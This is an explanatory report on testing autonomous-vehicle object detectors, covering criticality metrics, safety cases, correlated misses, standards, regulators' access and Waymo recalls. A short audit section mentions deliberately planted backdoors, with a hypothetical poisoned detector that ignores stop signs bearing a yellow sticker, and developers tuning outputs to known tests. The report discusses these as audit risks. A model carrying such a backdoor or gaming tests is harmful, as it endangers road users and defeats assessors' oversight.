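The method treats all results within a situation as independent trials with the same failure probability. Herd and colleagues concede that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night. Using narrower situations would help, but most would then contain very little data. The combined figure leaves out any situation that nobody thought to define. CUBICS, like mAP, also gives every miss the same weight, however dangerous it is.

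## Which detector errors endanger the vehicle

Recall and mAP treat all misses alike, so they cannot show which ones are dangerous. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall by the same amount as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

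### Distance, path and duration

A miss is relevant to a hazard if the object is in the vehicle's path or could enter it, if it is close enough that late detection leaves little room to brake, and if the miss lasts long enough to change how the vehicle drives. Kaul and colleagues combine distance and duration by calculating how hard the vehicle would have to brake. If the missed object moves at a constant speed, the required braking is

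$$a=\frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R-\Delta v\,t)}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $R$ is the distance, and $t$ is the vehicle's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 36 km/h, a stopped car 50 metres ahead requires 1.1 metres per second squared, and one 10 metres ahead requires 7.1. They rate anything below 2 as safe and anything above 6 as imminent danger. Each miss gets the highest value it reaches in any frame, so if the detector overlooks the car all the way from 50 metres to 10, the score rises from 1.1 to 7.1.

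The score for a false alarm is the average braking multiplied by the duration. A phantom car that required gentle braking over 24 frames therefore scored almost twice as high as one that required hard braking over three frames.

In tests of three detection systems on two sets of driving recordings, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the study's thresholds for criticality. On nuScenes, BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar, produced 3,440 phantom cars, compared with 36,239 for the lidar system AB3DMOT. But BEVFusion had more critical misses of cars, 919 compared with 696. The systems all ran at the same confidence cut-off, but a given confidence score does not mean the same thing for each system, so a different cut-off might change the comparison.

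The method accounts less well for the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues ignore lanes and score every object that could collide with the vehicle within five seconds if both accelerated or swerved within set limits. In about 90% of the critical misses of cars, the car was off the vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 metres. A stricter filter, which predicts a single path for each object, kept only 2% of the misses, but it could discard a car that later swerves. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which errors to inspect, not to certify a detector.

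Other metrics define relevance differently. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises undetected objects in zones where a collision is possible and accounts for how long detection takes. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because a lane detected in the wrong place can change which objects matter. Both papers caution that their scores do not guarantee a safe vehicle.

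### A found object in the wrong place

A detector can also endanger the vehicle by putting an object's box in the wrong place. Suppose a car ahead is 4.5 metres long. Seen from above, a box one metre too close and a box one metre too far away both have an IoU of 3.5/5.5 = 0.64 with the true box. The close box makes the vehicle stop early, while the far box leaves out the nearest metre of the car. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) therefore proposes counting a detection as wrong if it places the object's nearest surface too far away by more than a set margin.

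*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores each detected object by multiplying the share of the object that the box covers, as seen from the vehicle, by a distance ratio that falls below 1 when the box is too far away. The paper averages the result with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed, and calls the combined score NDS-USC.

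They also changed the training of SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans a path, so that covering the near side of an object counted for more. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. NDS fell too, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer choosing by NDS would have picked the version with more collisions. However, the test used recorded traffic, in which other road users cannot react to the planned path.

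### Do these scores predict crashes?

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated vehicle and compared their scores with the number of collisions. Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison from their earlier work. These are the correlations with collisions, ignoring the sign:

| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
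|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| NDS | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Average precision, near objects weighted more | 0.96 | not tested |
| NDS-USC | not tested | 0.93 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.77 | not tested |

In both studies, the score that emphasised nearby danger predicted collisions best. The planner-aware score in the last row measures how far the planned path moves when the planner receives the detector's boxes instead of the true ones. It did worse than plain average precision, perhaps because a path can shift by a metre and still be safe.

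With 16 detectors, these differences are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.97. Half of the detectors were copies saved midway through training, which probably widened the range of quality and made collisions easier to predict from any sensible score. A high correlation across such a range does not show that average precision can distinguish between two good detectors with nearly equal scores. Weighting by distance also made average precision a worse predictor of the overall driving score, which rewards completing the route as well as avoiding collisions.

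### Fourteen missed frames

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) studies a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The vehicle's tracker drops the car after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. These numbers come from *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), which derives them for a vehicle with a speed limit of 40 km/h and a detector that processes ten frames per second.

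In the worst case analysed, the vehicle starts braking gently 34.7 metres from the stopped car and has slowed to 7.9 metres per second when it is 19.65 metres away. The tracker then loses the car, and the vehicle accelerates at its maximum rate for 0.48 seconds. This leaves it travelling at 9.4 metres per second, 15.5 metres from the car. Emergency braking takes about 15.4 metres, so any longer interruption would cause a crash. At ten frames per second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames, and adding the tracker's nine frames gives 14.

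This calculation is part of a template for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Salay and colleagues call the template the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It links crashes to detector errors through hazardous misperception patterns, each of which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would be dangerous in it. For each pattern, the probability of a crash is

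$$P(\text{scenario})\times P(\text{errors}\mid\text{scenario})\times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{scenario, errors})$$

The safety case sums these products and adds an allowance for unlisted hazards. Only the middle factor depends directly on the detector, so a developer who retrains the network can keep most of the argument.

Salay and colleagues filled in the template for PointPillars, a lidar detector, using KITTI:

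1. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Adding a 99% margin for sampling error gives 6.7% and 11.0%.
2. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 is 0.0000115 in ordinary scenes and 0.0021 in crowded ones.
3. Weighting these by how often crowded scenes occur gives about 0.0001 per approach.
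4. They assume that the vehicle approaches a stopped car every 500 metres and that 14 misses always cause a crash.

The result is at most $2.2\times10^{-7}$ crashes per frame, or about one every 5,000 kilometres. This limit is cautious, because 14 scattered misses would often do no harm, but it is still much too high to support a claim of safety. Crowded scenes make up 3.5% of the frames but contribute 89% of the limit, mainly because a sample of 67 frames needs a large margin. Labelling more crowded scenes would be the cheapest way to tighten the limit.

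### When misses come in runs

Step 2 depends heavily on whether misses are independent from frame to frame. If they were, a detector that misses a car in 10% of frames would have a $0.1^9$ chance, or one in a billion, of missing it in nine given consecutive frames. But misses in consecutive video frames are not independent, because whatever caused one miss will probably still be there a tenth of a second later.

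A simple model adds one number, the probability $r$ that a miss is followed by another. The chance of nine misses in a row is then $0.1\times r^8$. The detector can still miss 10% of frames overall, as long as misses start less often:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Nine given frames all missed | Fourteen given frames all missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 trillion |
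| 50% | 1 in 2,560 | 1 in 82,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 60 | 1 in 180 |
| 90% | 1 in 23 | 1 in 39 |

If a detector misses an object in 10% of frames, and the probability $r$ that one miss is followed by another is 80%, nine misses in a row are about 17 million times as likely as they would be if misses were independent at the same rate. A black-box tester can estimate $r$ from labelled video by counting how often one miss follows another, and can use a temporal requirement to limit the number of consecutive misses.

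Even this model may be too optimistic, because $r$ is the same for every car. Salay and colleagues concede that independence fails for unusual cars, where one miss probably means that the detector will also miss the car in every later frame. If the detector fails in every frame for one stopped car in 1,000, the probability of a dangerous sequence is at least 0.001 per approach, which is ten times their limit, but the measured miss rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points.

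### A monitor with readable rules

Salvi and colleagues wanted to identify the conditions in which a detector is unreliable, in terms a person can check. Their monitor uses the weather, road type and time of day, and image measurements such as brightness and contrast. It needs only a record of which images the detector got wrong, not access to the network.

The monitor groups similar conditions and learns a rule for each group, such as "if the conditions resemble a dark, clear night on a city street, the detector is unreliable". The rules are fuzzy, meaning that an image can belong to a group to some degree. Its degree of membership in group $k$ is

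$$\mu_k(o)=\frac{1}{1+\lVert o-p_k\rVert^2/\sigma_k^2}$$

where $o$ describes the image's conditions, $p_k$ is the typical example of the group and $\sigma_k$ is the group's spread. An image exactly like the typical example has a membership of 1, and one that differs from it by $\sigma_k$ has a membership of 0.5. The monitor updates its groups after each training image, so developers can extend it when new data arrive.

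Salvi and colleagues used YOLOv5x6, a large version of YOLOv5, as the detector, with 6,127 BDD images for training and 2,626 for testing. The monitor formed ten groups and marked two as unreliable: dark, clear nights on city streets, and a certain kind of overcast day on city streets. They then wrote an operational design domain that excludes such conditions.

For the remaining eight groups, they filled in the ISCaP template and obtained a limit of $5.1\times10^{-4}$ crashes per frame, over 2,000 times that of Salay and colleagues. Taken literally, this limit would allow a crash about every two kilometres. It is so high mainly because the calculation treats a single miss as a crash. The calculation cannot use the 14-frame sequence that motivates the study because the BDD images are stills.

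They also tested the monitor as an alarm and compared it with other classifiers trained on the same data. A miss counted as hazardous if the missed car was in the vehicle's path. The published rates imply that there were only about 13 such misses, from which the share each monitor caught can be calculated:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with needless alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 40% | 43% |
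| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses. It raised few alarms of any kind, so few were needless. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to gain because they had already excluded the unreliable conditions, but about 13 hazardous misses remained. They say in their abstract that the monitor increases safety more than other monitors do, but these results do not support that. Its readable rules may still help engineers describe where a detector is weak.

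### From detection rates to braking

Instead of counting dangerous sequences, a tester can calculate how likely the vehicle is to stop in time. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, do this for a car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary obstacle. They treat the detector as a black box and record only the distance to the obstacle and whether the detector finds it:

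1. **Divide the distance into bins**, for example 5 metres wide.
2. **Calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin.** They use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is never narrower than its stated confidence requires. All the intervals must hold at once, so with 20 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.75%.
3. **Widen each interval.** Detection is easier at the near end of a bin than at the far end. They fit an S-shaped curve (a logistic regression) to all the data, read off how much it changes within the bin, and add that amount to both sides of the interval.
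4. **Build an abstract model of the braking system.** It contains a limited number of combinations of speed and distance. A detection lets the car brake gently or fully, depending on how close a collision is, and a miss means no braking at that moment. Where rounding leaves the next combination uncertain, the model allows every possibility.
5. **Run a probabilistic model checker.** This program, called PRISM, calculates the lowest and highest probability that the car stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle, over all the detection probabilities that the intervals allow.

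A much smaller model illustrates step 5. Suppose the car avoids a crash if it detects the obstacle at least once in three attempts, and the detection probability is between 0.6 and 0.8 each time. The probability of avoiding a crash is then between $1-0.4^3=0.936$ and $1-0.2^3=0.992$. A tester who used only the midpoint of 0.7 would report 0.973, which is too high if the true detection probability is 0.6.

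A wider bin contains more images, but the detection probability varies more across it, so step 3 has to widen the interval more. In a test with an artificial detector, the detection probability was 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40. If one bin covers that whole range and the detector finds the obstacle in 100 of 200 images, the 95% interval is 43% to 57%, and step 3 widens it to between 18% and 82%. A bin from 34 to 36 metres might contain only 40 images. If the detector finds the obstacle in 20 of them, the interval is 34% to 66% before step 3 and 29% to 71% after.

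Cleaveland and colleagues then used a classification variant of YOLO11 in the CARLA driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 images from 500 drives at a constant 6 metres per second. In 500 separate braking tests, which started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times. The true probability of safety was therefore about 34%, with a 95% interval of 30% to 38%. They compared this with the range each method predicted:

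| Method | Did its range contain the true probability? |
|---|---|
| Measured detection rates without intervals | never |
| Intervals without the widening in step 3 | only with narrow bins |
| Intervals from the S-shaped curve alone | not with narrow bins |
| Full method | at every bin width they tried |

The first method in the table comes from earlier published work, so it is a serious baseline. The S-shaped curve alone had worked almost perfectly for the artificial detector because that detector's probabilities followed exactly such a curve, but the real network's probabilities did not.

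The full method's ranges were also quite wide with large bins, as Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge, and a very wide range is of little use even if it contains the true value. Their proof that the range is reliable assumes that the curve changes at least as much within each bin as the real detection probability does. The proof also requires independent images, but the 181,000 images came from 500 drives, an average of 362 per drive, and images from the same drive may not be independent. The model makes detection depend only on distance, so it could overestimate safety if the detector missed one kind of car throughout an approach, which a test with a single Prius could not reveal.

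### Testing the detector or the whole vehicle

Testing a detector alone is much faster than testing it in a simulated vehicle. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate a detector's scores from recorded data, but three days to test one detector in simulation on only 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) also lists scalability as the main advantage of component tests. Because testers can try thousands of images, these tests are better for seeking out rare failures, such as failing to detect people in unusual clothing.

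Whole-vehicle tests can find dangers that arise from how components interact. For example, a detector might miss a car for three frames, which is harmless if the tracker keeps undetected objects for nine frames but not if it keeps them for two. A test of the detector alone would give the same result in both cases.

A vehicle can also pass despite errors in the detector. *MoDitector* (2025) added random noise to the outputs of the perception, prediction and planning modules in turn. The vehicle seldom failed unless the noise was extreme. This shows that the rest of the system can tolerate many errors, but random noise is a mild test because it rarely makes the same car disappear for 14 consecutive frames, an error that detectors are more likely to make.

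Studies disagree on how well component tests predict driving performance, partly because they examine different components. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) calls component tests ineffective for driving networks because small prediction errors do not show whether the vehicle will eventually fail. Schreier and colleagues cite a study of steering networks with a similar finding, and a later replication with better methods that found closer agreement between component and vehicle tests. For planners, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that the distance between the planned path and a recorded one had no meaningful correlation with driving quality. In a 2023 competition, the planner that scored best on recorded data drove poorly in simulation. Schreier and colleagues found encouragingly strong correlations for detectors, but they used only one planner, and another might depend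 on the detected boxes differently.

When a vehicle crashes, it is hard to show that the detector was responsible. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) points out that errors in several components can produce the same crash, and that the vehicle's constant corrections can hide the effect of any one error. A missed pedestrian in the log just before a collision does not prove that the detector caused it, since the detector may miss pedestrians on most drives without consequence.

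In a simulator, the tester can repeat the drive with the true bounding boxes in place of the detector's. If the vehicle no longer crashes, the detector's errors were necessary for the crash, but they may not be the only cause. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian half a second late and the planner sets the speed 10 km/h too high. Correcting either error might prevent the collision, so the tester should repeat the drive with each correction separately. Replacing the boxes requires access to the connection between the detector and the planner, but not to the network itself.

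*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) sets requirements for both the vehicle and its machine learning components, then searches simulated scenes for component failures that lead to vehicle failures. A developer who has found 1,000 missed objects could use the same idea to decide which misses to fix first, by reproducing each one in several traffic situations and counting how often the vehicle crashes.

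## What standards and outside assessors require

A developer who knows which detector errors could cause a crash still has to convince other people that those errors are rare enough, usually with a safety case. Industry standards describe what a safety case should contain, and regulators or hired assessors decide how much of it to check themselves.

### What four standards ask of a detector

**ISO 26262**, the functional-safety standard, requires engineers to identify hazards, derive safety requirements from them, and show that hardware or software faults will not violate those requirements. It takes the specification as given. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW developed and won approval for a system that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. They point out that if no requirement mentions potholes, ISO 26262 does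 not require anyone to examine how the vehicle handles them. Their main objection is that the standard expects engineers to resolve every error they identify. If a detector must find every pedestrian within 50 metres, enough testing will always find one it missed.

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any fault, requires developers to look for scenarios that cause such hazards, improve the system, and keep monitoring it after release. For self-driving vehicles, it also suggests dividing the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for each component. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard is vague about how to do this.

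**ISO/PAS 8800** adapts both standards to machine learning. Hawkins (2025) lists the developer's main obligations in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The developer must trace each requirement on the network to a vehicle requirement or a known cause of failure, manage the datasets throughout their life, and justify the choice of model. Every test needs a pass or fail criterion, and the developer must assess how the vehicle's computer differs from the one used in development. Werling and colleagues object that the standard assumes someone has already worked out the network's performance target, a step ISO 21448 leaves vague.

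**UL 4600** requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its perception and machine learning, and an independent assessment of that case. The developer chooses the tests and must justify the choice. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated vehicles, and UL 4600 as a supplement to them.

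None of the four specifies a minimum recall for detecting pedestrians. Each developer has to propose a figure and argue for it, so an assessor has to judge the argument as well as the test result.

### From missed stop signs to a test score

Hawkins works through ISO/PAS 8800 for a camera detector that finds traffic signs. In outline, the safety argument runs from the vehicle down to a test:

1. The vehicle misses no more than a permitted number of stop signs per 1,000 miles.
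2. To achieve this, the detector must find stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. There is also a limit on false detections.
3. To show this, the detector must reach an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs, including in specified levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.
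4. The images used for training and testing represent the vehicle's camera and roads, and their labels are accurate.
5. In the test, the chosen network keeps an mAP of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a setting of 0.5.

Suppose an assessor can run the detector on labelled images but has no internal access and no development records. The assessor can check some of these links and has to take the developer's word for others:

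| Link in the argument | What the assessor can check | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| The permitted misses justify the 95% and 80-metre figures | the arithmetic | the vehicle's braking, the number of signs per mile, how many frames the decision software needs |
| An mAP of 0.90 implies success in 95% of frames | both figures, on the same labelled video | nothing |
| The images represent the vehicle's roads | performance on newly collected images | where the developer's images came from and who labelled them |
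| The team had good reasons for choosing this network | nothing | the development log |
| The final test was independent | performance on secret images | who compiled the test set, and whether anyone trained on it |
| The mAP in haze is at least 0.90 | the result, by repeating the test | that the vehicle runs the same network |

Almost everything in the last column describes how the developer built the detector and the vehicle, which activations or candidate boxes would not show. DeepCert, the method behind the haze result, is a partial exception because it combines testing with formal verification, and the verification needs the weights.

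The assessor can also find weaknesses in this argument without any access. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs and ranks no false alarm above them has an average precision of 0.90, but it fails the 95% requirement. Hawkins states that the developer must justify the mAP threshold, and this example shows why. The 95% requirement also has a weakness, because it counts frames rather than signs. A detector that misses one stop sign in 20 in every frame, and finds the others every time, would meet it. If the vehicle passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it would miss ten of them.

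Hawkins wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver. The haze result is hard to interpret against that standard because the test involved no drivers and a haze setting of 0.5 does not correspond to any stated visibility in metres. The images in the example also come from German roads and a different camera, although the vehicle is meant for the UK. The engineers removed signs that the UK does not use and judged the cameras comparable. An assessor could test that judgement with a few thousand labelled images from British roads.

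### What regulators can see

The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts: a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation that countries such as the United States can write into their own law. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30, it counts as adopted after six months, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the member countries object.

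Both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). How closely an authority will examine a detector probably depends on the official guidance, which was still under revision in September. In October, the European Commission listed safety-case evidence among the subjects needing further work. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global text also required a recorder for safety-related data, with outputs in standard formats, and required the manufacturer to help interpret them. The recorder could help crash investigators, but only with the signals it stores.

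The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules and divides the manufacturer's documents into three parts. The approval authority receives a short information document and a formal package, which describes the system's functions, software architecture and sensors, and how each input affects its behaviour. The manufacturer keeps the third part, the confidential safety analyses and validation results, but must let the authority inspect it, for example at the manufacturer's offices. The authority then makes spot checks, tests selected functions on a track, and observes the vehicle on real roads. The tests must include some scenarios critical for detection, such as an object that is hard to detect.

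The required documents do not include weights, gradients or activations. The authority may not even have black-box access to the detector, because a track test shows how the vehicle moves but not which boxes the detector draws. If the vehicle stops for a dummy pedestrian, the camera detector may have found the dummy, or the lidar may have found it after the camera detector missed it.

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) introduced a more specific test. Until then, the EU had allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle, and the amendment prepares for lifting that cap for automated parking. The manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that the system can detect. Testers place an object of that size in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and the vehicle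 must stop for it each time. This is a black-box test in which the manufacturer chooses the target. Parliamentary committees have since backed mutual recognition of national authorisations for automated vehicles, and a vote by the full Parliament was expected in December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves an automated driving system before it goes on the road. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global text in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but it would have to go through a domestic process before any of the text could bind US companies. NHTSA receives crash reports and recall filings, and it can demand records when it investigates a defect. It therefore has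 some access to development records after something has gone wrong, but no routine access to detectors.

More access would not help an authority that lacked the time to use it. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes a way to approve low-speed automated vehicles in the UK. The regulator would receive a report on the safety case instead of the full case, partly because the full case might be impractical to scrutinise.

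### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that it is not. Their argument concerns AI systems in general, and much of it has language models in mind. It rests on six premises:

1. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they overlook unusual failures such as deliberately planted backdoors.
2. Auditors who see only inputs and outputs cannot study a system's components separately or trace a problem to one of them.
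3. Results depend on which inputs the auditors choose. A developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those inputs and leave the underlying flaw in place.
4. Explanations of a system's behaviour that use only its outputs are often unreliable.
5. Access to weights and gradients allows stronger attacks, and training the system further can reveal harmful abilities that ordinary queries do not.
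6. Development records help auditors design better tests and trace problems to data or to decisions.

Casper and colleagues conclude that a high-scrutiny audit needs access to both the system's internals and its development records, and that auditors should always state what access they had.

Detectors have too many possible inputs to test them all, but this matters less for estimating a failure rate, which needs only random sampling. Random sampling would not reveal a backdoor, though. If someone had tampered with the training data so that the detector misses stop signs with a certain yellow sticker, no ordinary sample of roads would contain that sticker.

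Hidden components are a problem when assessing detectors, because candidate boxes have explained a miss in some cases. But an assessor can often learn a lot from each module's outputs without examining the network's internals. The concern about known tests also applies to detectors, especially where regulations publish their scenarios. The remedy is to test on images the developer has never seen, which does not require access to the weights.

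Explanations matter more to an engineer repairing a detector than to an assessor deciding whether it misses too many pedestrians. Stronger attacks find failures with less effort, as HyNeA did by using gradients, but a black-box search found failures too. The concern that someone could bring out a model's dangerous skill by retraining it applies to language models but hardly to a vehicle's detector, which only draws boxes and which passengers cannot retrain.

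The premise about development records carries over best. In the stop-sign example, they were most of what the assessor lacked.

Google took the opposite view when it lobbied the EU over its AI Act in 2021. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but there are good arguments for black-box assessment of detectors:

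- **It works across suppliers and versions.** An assessor can give the same images to any detector and compare the misses. Activations from two different networks are not comparable, and a rule that required candidate boxes before suppression would not suit detectors that have no suppression step. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick praised the new UN regulation for being technology neutral, in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).
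- **It protects trade secrets.** The supplier reveals only what the product does. Casper and colleagues would reply that auditors can work through a restricted interface or at the company's premises. The EU already uses on-site inspection for confidential documents.
- **It tests the product that people will use.** The assessor can run the compiled detector on the vehicle's own computer, so the test includes any differences from the developer's original network.

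These are strong reasons to include black-box tests in every assessment. They are not reasons to withhold the training data or the development log.

Werling and colleagues criticise black-box testing at the level of the whole vehicle. A company that builds a vehicle first and then tries to prove its safety by driving would need a large fleet and many years, a problem they call the "approval trap". Their alternative uses knowledge of the system's design. Suppose a vehicle has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability by adding one to the misses and two to the encounters, which gives

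$$p_1=\frac{1}{1002},\qquad p_2=\frac{2}{1002},\qquad p_3=\frac{3}{1002}$$

If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3\approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

An assessor who saw only whether the vehicle stopped would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as much data. Werling and colleagues call their approach grey-box, but in this example the assessor can work from the output of each sensor's detection software, without access to the insides of the three networks.

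As with the freight train's redundant channels, the saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to all three sensors, the true failure probability is at least nine times the estimate, and 1,000 encounters have a 90% chance of including no such pedestrian.

### Waymo's construction-zone recall

On June 8, 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on July 2, describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, in one event on April 11 and five on April 19, vehicles did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place to improve how its vehicles handled closures.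 On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

The filing attributes the defect to the vehicles wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. It leaves the cause field blank and lists only the whole driving system as a component, so it does not show that an object detector failed. Even in Phoenix, "did not recognize" could mean that the detector missed the sign, that it misclassified the sign, or that other software did not work out that the sign closed the ramp.

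The two reasons call for different tests. If the vehicles failed to recognise construction zones, testing the detector on labelled images of cones and closure signs might have exposed the problem before release. If they recognised the zones but prioritised something else, the detector could have passed all of these tests, and only a test of the whole vehicle would have revealed the defect.

Two other Waymo recalls show that defects can lie outside detection. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes vehicles that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and could set off again too early. Measuring the detector's recall on floods and school buses would not have revealed either defect.

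Twelve of the 13 construction-zone incidents also happened on only two days. Vehicles with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, but it is unclear from the filing whether each day's incidents happened at one site. If they did, the 13 incidents are closer to two or three independent failures, because incidents at the same site are related in much the same way as video frames from a single encounter.

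### What a software update does to earlier evidence

Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and had updated every affected vehicle by June 29. The update improves the recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority than other hazards, and makes the vehicle slow down when it detects that it may be in one. After the rollout, any test results for the old software were for a version no longer in use on the road.

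The EU rules deal with this partly by requiring software to carry an identifier, which must change whenever an update alters a function that the rules cover. The manufacturer must also notify the authority of any change to the sensors or how they are installed, and the authority then reassesses them. The identifier shows which version a test result belongs to, but not how much of the old evidence still holds after an update.

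Which evidence remains valid after an update depends on what changed. If the developer retrains the detector, the labelled images remain useful, but all earlier results on them are out of date. If only the planner changes, the detector's recall stays the same, but the recall that the vehicle needs may change. In Hawkins's example, an update that raised the vehicle's maximum speed could make the 80-metre requirement too short. Waymo's update changed both recognition and priorities, so it affected both kinds of evidence.

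A retrained detector can score better overall and still miss objects that the old version found. Suppose the old detector missed 100 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians and the new one misses 90. The new detector may have found 50 of the 100 that the old one missed, but missed 40 that the old one found. The difference between 50 and 40 could easily be due to chance, so the tester cannot conclude that the new version is better. The 40 new misses also need checking, since they might all be people beside parked cars. This comparison is black-box and takes little extra work if the tester has kept the old detector's output boxes.

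Frequent updates create a further problem if the developer keeps testing until a version passes. Under the zero-failure rule, a detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tries 20 such versions, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$. If the developer reuses the same images instead, they can learn which ones the detector fails on and train on similar scenes. Hawkins's example avoids some of this by using one set of images to choose among candidate networks and another, compiled by people outside the development team, for the final check. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the developer has already run on the final set, because this can't be determined from the detector's outputs or weights.
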